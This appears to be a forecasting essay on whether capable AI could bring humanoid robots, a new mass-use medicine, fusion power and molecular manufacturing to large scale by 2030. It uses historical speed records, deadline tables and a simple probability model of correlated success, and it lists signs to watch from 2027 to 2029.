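Driverless taxis are a good test because the AI has to work in the physical world, among people who never agreed to use it. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. In October 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020.

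Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. It still served only six American metropolitan areas then, with about 3,000 cars. In China, Baidu said its cars were giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in late 2025.

By these dates, the formative phase lasted eleven years, from the start of the project to public service, and growth was then as fast as that of many wartime products. The long preparation fits the past rates, but the later growth suggests that a working system can spread quickly, at least while it is small. AI would have to shorten preparation like that of 2009 to 2020, when engineers were dealing with rare situations on the road and building up evidence of safety. Better AI would probably help more with the engineering than with the safety evidence.

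In a business where a company can lose its licence over one accident, the more aggressive adopter can end up slower. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, expanded faster in San Francisco than its safety record could support. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. California suspended its permit, and General Motors stopped paying for the taxi service in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Waymo was more cautious and now leads the American market.

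### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that chooses the next one. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. The robots had made powders quickly, but the software had misread some of the X-ray measurements used to identify them.

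Later results have been narrower and easier to check. In 2025 engineers at North Carolina State University described a system that keeps chemicals flowing and measures them continuously, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier methods in the same time. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them over six rounds, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. The companies reported their own results, and most of the work involved a single, easily measured protein.

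These experiments support a value of m around ten for some laboratory work. They went quickly because the reactions took hours or less and a machine could measure the result. A field trial of wheat takes a season, and testing whether a battery lasts ten years takes far longer than a mixing experiment unless engineers have a reliable accelerated test. A protein that is cheaper to make in a small dish may also not be cheaper to make in a factory tank, where mixing and temperature are harder to control.

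### Estimating one technology at a time

Because s differs so much between technologies, we can't use an average to predict when a particular one will arrive. That is a reason to estimate how long a stated number of AIs would need for each technology separately, as Epoch AI proposed in July 2026. Epoch AI considers economic growth a poor substitute for these estimates. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology.

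One of its examples is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The researcher also has to state how fast the AIs run and what machines they control. One simple assumption is that an AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single advanced chip. The researcher can then change the assumptions to see which ones affect the date most.

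The method builds on exploratory engineering, in which people work out whether a future machine is possible and how someone might build it. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years before such satellites existed. Starting from a published design for a self-copying probe and a procedure for taking planets apart, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the reachable universe. Neither study includes an estimate of how much sooner a large AI workforce could complete the work.

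Epoch AI argues that researchers can start by modeling a billion AIs that are only as good as top human experts, even if, as critics might say, nobody can model a superintelligence. If those AIs could build the technology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise, the study would at least identify the obstacle that held them up, and people could then argue about whether greater intelligence would remove it. That result would be less conclusive, because a smarter AI might find a different route.

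To forecast wide use, the method needs to cover what happens after the first working device. Denain and Rivière's count of robot gears does this for one product. A full study of a new battery or medicine would also have to estimate how long it takes to test the product, get it approved and persuade people to use it, and estimate separately how much of each delay more intelligence could not remove.

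## What would have to happen, and by when, for several technologies to reach scale by 2030?

General-purpose robots could still reach large scale by the end of 2030 if AI could match the best human experts at research, planning and management by about mid-2028. A new kind of medicine would need such AI by about mid-2027, except in an emergency. Fusion power and molecular manufacturing would not reach scale in time even if such AI arrived now, unless engineers broke several records.

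Each of these dates is the target date minus the shortest times that the remaining stages have taken in the past. This method is generous because it assumes record speed at every stage. A forecaster who argues that AI would break these records has to say which ones and by how much.

| Target for the end of 2030 | Status in late 2026 | Stages left, with shortest times | Latest date for capable AI |
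|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million general-purpose robots a year | About 50,000 humanoids a year, few doing useful work | New design, 5 months; 20-fold growth in output, 2 years | Mid-2028 |
| A new kind of medicine used by 100 million people | Not yet designed | Tests, trials and review, 3 years 4 months; first 100 million users, about 2.5 months | Mid-2027, or late 2029 in an emergency |
| Fusion supplying 1% of world electricity | No device has produced net electricity | First full-size plant, just under 2 years; about 100 more, just over 3 years | Late 2025 |
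| A commercial factory using molecular manufacturing | No general-purpose machine that builds atom by atom | Working machine, 4 years; factory, just under 2 years | Early 2025 |

### Ten million robots a year

Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid robot production will reach a rate of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, which is consistent with 2026 shipments. If output kept doubling every nine months, the rate would be about 500,000 a year at the end of 2028. If robots could do most manual work by then, and output began to grow 4.47-fold a year, as American tank production did in the Second World War, the rate would reach 10 million a year at the end of 2030.

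Engineers would first need to settle on a design. In 1940 an American company flew the first Mustang fighter about five months after Britain ordered it. At that speed, AI would have to arrive by mid-2028 for several technologies to reach scale by 2030.

Mid-2027 is a safer deadline. Denain and Rivière applied wartime growth rates to a demand shock at the end of 2027 and got 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They lowered their estimate to 5 to 10 million after counting factories and gears. Even the lower estimate depends on the robots having fairly simple hands. Tesla's current robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many gears. The expanded gear supply that could support 5 million simple robots would then support fewer than 2 million.

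Capable AI might take much longer than five months to produce capable robots. Binder expects a short gap, because an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so he thinks control has held robots back more than hardware has. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing workers at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it ran around the clock. But a remote-controlled arm in a nuclear laboratory doesn't have to survive years of factory shifts, and Tesla was still having trouble with its robots' hands breaking in late 2026.

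On the mid-2028 schedule, the world would have about 7 million humanoid robots at the end of 2030. Even if each did the work of three people, they would do about 5% of the world's factory work, which is well short of transformative scale.

### A new medicine for 100 million people

On the fastest ordinary schedule, a drug takes about three years and four months to go from design to approval. Once available, Covid vaccines reached their first 100 million people in about two and a half months, faster than any medicine for daily use has spread. For a new drug to match both speeds and reach 100 million people by the end of 2030, the AI that designs it would have to be ready by mid-June 2027. If the drug took a year to reach that many people, which would still be extraordinary, the deadline would have been August 2026.

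In an emergency, developing a drug and getting it to 100 million people could take about 13 months, the time from the publication of the Covid virus's genome to the first 100 million people vaccinated. AI could then arrive as late as November 2029 and the drug could still reach that scale by the end of 2030. But the drug would need the same head start that the Covid vaccines had.

To reach 100 million people, a medicine also has to treat a very common condition, such as high blood pressure or ageing. None of the leading AI-designed drugs treats a condition common enough. Zasocitinib, for example, treats psoriasis, which affects only about 100 million people, so it would have to reach nearly all of them. Drugs for very common conditions also need the longest safety records, so the medicines with the most potential users are among the least likely to be approved quickly.

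### Fusion in late 2026

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists measure progress by Q, the fusion energy a machine produces divided by the energy that heats its fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility in California has passed Q = 1, first in December 2022. Its lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released. A machine can therefore pass Q = 1 and still be far from useful, and no device has produced more electricity than it consumes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*

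Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) counts 42 active devices in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. Some have briefly achieved high fusion performance, and a French machine held a plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, for 1,337 seconds. None combines high performance with the long running times and equipment a power station needs. According to the report, many of the dates for future machines are developers' own targets, which nobody has independently checked.

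The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is probably closest to passing Q = 1 with magnets. Its test machine, SPARC, was about 80% complete in July 2026 (Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says SPARC will start "in coming months". By October the company was aiming to switch it on within the next year (Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*).

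The company has some reason for confidence. Physicists who reviewed the early design worried most about the magnets, and engineers have now tested 13 of the main ones with consistent results. The company designed SPARC for a Q above 10, which leaves plenty of margin over Q = 1. But it will start SPARC at low power and raise the power gradually, so reaching Q = 1 will take some time. SPARC also won't generate electricity. The company plans to do that with ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia that is still going through permitting and that it hopes to connect to the grid in the early 2030s.

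Another American company, Helion, has an earlier target. It must supply Microsoft by 2028 or pay penalties under their contract. In April 2026 its chief executive said the plan was on track but added, "I worry about it". The company had not yet put up the building for the plant, and its prototype had reached 150 million degrees Celsius, short of the 250 to 300 million it says it needs. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the company was hedging on its timeline. In October, Helion was still aiming for 2028, according to *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment* (UA.News).

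Governments are planning for later dates. China hopes to reach Q = 1 around 2030 with a machine called BEST and to have commercial fusion power by 2050. On 4 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy to have two test facilities by the early 2030s and rules in place by 2034 so that companies can build the first plants (World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026)).

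#### The hundred plants

One per cent of the world's electricity is about 310 terawatt-hours a year. A plant like ARC, running 90% of the time, would generate about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, so supplying that 1% would take roughly a hundred plants, or 40 gigawatts. Nearly 90 gigawatts of ordinary nuclear reactors were under construction in July 2026, according to International Energy Agency figures in allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026). Fusion companies, which have yet to build one plant, would therefore need almost half as much capacity under construction as the conventional nuclear industry, which has seventy years of experience. The conventional industry connected only three reactors to the grid in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026).

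The fastest-built large fission reactors, in Japan, took a little over three years to build. At that speed, companies would have to start building all hundred fusion plants by about the end of September 2027. They would want to see one full-size plant working first. The fastest comparable step, from Fermi's experimental pile to the Hanford reactor, took just under two years, and Hanford made no electricity. Capable AI would therefore have had to arrive by late 2025, and even then engineers would have needed a machine with Q above 1 to start from.

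A government could skip the trial plant and order all hundred at once, but it would have to do so at about the time SPARC first runs, and any flaw in the design would be in every plant. The plants would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, as fuel. A plant of ARC's size would burn roughly 50 kilograms a year, about twice the world's civilian stock, so each would have to make its own tritium from lithium, which nobody has yet done on that scale.

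### Molecular manufacturing in late 2026

Molecular manufacturing would build objects by putting atoms or small molecules exactly where a design requires them. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in 1986 and published detailed designs in 1992. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they assemble proteins one amino acid at a time, but they make only chains of amino acids, while Drexler's machines would make stiff materials, motors and computers.

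Laboratories have shown parts of this. In 1989 IBM researchers used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. Others have since placed single phosphorus atoms in silicon and folded DNA into chosen shapes. In 2013 chemists in Manchester described a small molecular machine that links three amino acids in order. It takes many hours, whereas a ribosome can add up to 20 amino acids a second. No laboratory is publicly known to have built a general-purpose machine of the kind Drexler described, let alone one that could copy itself.

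Scientists disagree about whether such machines are possible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat to fit around a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler replied that his designs would not need such fingers and would hold molecules in position as enzymes do. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what these systems could do, and recommended experiments.

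Self-copying is central to the idea because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them. A device that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram, so making a gram a day would take about 600 billion devices. One device could multiply to that number in 39 doublings, which would take about six weeks at one doubling a day. The date when production could begin therefore depends almost entirely on how long it takes to invent the first self-copying machine.

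Historical comparisons for this stage are loose. Fermi's pile, the first nuclear reactor, ran four years after chemists split uranium, and the first Hanford reactor started just under two years later. At that pace, AI would have had to start work in early 2025 for a factory to open by the end of 2030. If the machine took one or two years to invent, as Ajeya Cotra's forecast implies, and the factory still took just under two years to build, AI would have to start between early 2027 and early 2028.

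Molecular manufacturing has an advantage over medicine because chemical reactions take tiny fractions of a second, the underlying physics is well understood, and no patients need to be monitored for side effects. AI might therefore be able to test many designs in simulation, but researchers would still have to build the early machines with slow, delicate instruments. Epoch AI knows of no public study of how much time many AIs working a hundred times as fast as people would save.

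### Three technologies with one cause

If one cause drives several technologies, they are much more likely to succeed together than if each succeeded or failed independently. As an illustration, not an estimate for the four cases above, suppose there is a 20% chance that capable AI arrives early. If it does, each of three technologies has a 50% chance of reaching scale by 2030. If it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. In either case, the three outcomes are independent of each other.

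chance for each technology = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%

chance for all three = 0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 2.5%

Multiplying three 14% chances together gives 0.3%, so ignoring the common cause makes a cascade look about nine times less likely than it is. The table shows the effect of changing the chance of early AI.

| Chance of early capable AI | Chance for each technology | Chance for all three | Chance if all three were independent |
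|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Even if early AI were certain, the three technologies would have only a one-in-eight chance of arriving together. The chance of a cascade is more sensitive to how much AI helps than to whether it arrives early. Halving the chance of early AI from 20% to 10% halves the chance of a cascade, but halving each technology's chance of success with AI from 50% to 25% cuts it about eightfold, to 0.3%. So disagreements about trials, gears and permits matter at least as much as disagreements about AI timelines.

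Real technologies would also affect one another directly. Robots could raise the joint chance by building fusion plants, but they could also lower it by competing with those plants for machine tools and electricity. In the example with a 20% chance of early AI, at least one of the three technologies succeeds 29% of the time, so a single success would be far more likely than a cascade.

### Technologies already growing fast

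Some technologies could reach large scale around 2030 without help from new AI. If solar output keeps doubling every three years while total electricity use grows by 3.5% a year, solar's share of world electricity will rise from 7% in 2024 to about 23% in 2030, passing the 20% threshold. If output doubles every five years instead, the share will reach about 13%.

Annual installations of grid batteries have been doubling every 13 months. Even if the doubling time slowed to two years, companies would install about 560 gigawatts in 2030, eight times as much as in 2024. Drone output would grow from about 16 million in 2025 to about 56 million in 2030 at its recent pace. About 29 million Americans take GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, and that number would pass 100 million in fewer than two doublings.

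Success in these cases would be weak evidence of an AI speed-up. Suppose solar power had a 50% chance of passing 20% by 2030 without early capable AI and a 60% chance with it. Passing that threshold would raise a 20% belief in early AI to only 23%. If one of the three technologies in the example had a 5% chance of success without early AI and a 50% chance with it, its success would raise the same belief to 71%. A sharp fall in solar power's doubling time would be stronger evidence than its passing 20%, especially if other industries sped up too.

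### What a cascade by 2030 assumes

The assumptions below are listed from the largest departure from precedent to the smallest. The order is a judgment, since they can't all be measured on the same scale.

1. AI invents a new kind of machine and puts it into production within about three years. Fission took about 14 years to go from Fermi's pile to the first commercial-scale power station, Calder Hall in England, and about 25 to supply 1% of the world's electricity. A cascade can avoid this assumption by leaving out fusion and molecular manufacturing, but it then has to find its third technology among things that already work, such as driverless vehicles.
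2. Several technologies come into wide use within five years of each other. In the two best-known clusters of inventions, wide use was spread over about 40 and 55 years.
3. A new medicine for a common condition goes from design to 100 million users in under four years. Only Covid vaccines have done this, and they did it in an emergency.
4. Robot output grows about 4.5-fold a year for two years without a war. Grid batteries, among the fastest-growing physical products in peacetime, grew about 1.9-fold a year.
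5. Capable AI arrives by mid-2027 or mid-2028. This would be a new kind of event, but it would continue a trend that has repeatedly outrun forecasts. Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers who called their own outlook "wild" in a 2025 podcast, expected fairly competent AI agents by 2030 and economic growth of 10% a year only by 2035.
6. Investors pay for factories before the products have proved themselves. Governments did this for vaccines, and technology companies are doing it for data centres.

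### Signs to watch from 2027 to 2029

The table shows what each technology would have to achieve to stay on course for its 2030 target. For robots and medicine, it uses the latest possible schedule.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 200,000 humanoids a year, with gear makers ordering equipment for a tenfold expansion | 500,000 a year, most of them going to factories and warehouses | More than 2 million a year |
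| New medicine | AI-designed candidate for a common condition in animal tests | Success in Phase 1 | Phase 3 under way, with factories already being built |
| Fusion | SPARC past Q = 1, and construction started on about a hundred plants | Net electricity from at least one plant | Most of the hundred plants more than half built |
| Molecular manufacturing | Several laboratories able to build the same useful part atom by atom | A machine that builds a working copy of itself | First factory under construction |

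Some of these signs would be weak evidence about AI. SPARC could pass Q = 1 in 2027, but its engineers settled the design years earlier. A hundred construction sites would be much stronger evidence, because no company has announced anything close to that.

An industrial explosion may show up in prices before it shows up in output. Binder expects it to begin with a scramble for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive, and factories might hire more people. A fall in the price of humanoid robots alone could reflect manufacturers' growing experience. A jump in orders for machine tools, gears and transformers across many countries would be stronger evidence of a general boom, though a war could also cause such a jump.

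If most humanoid robots are still going to theme parks and research laboratories at the end of 2028, makers would have to increase output faster than American tank production grew to reach 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If no AI-designed medicine for a common condition has entered human trials by the end of 2028, it would take an emergency to get one to 100 million people in time.
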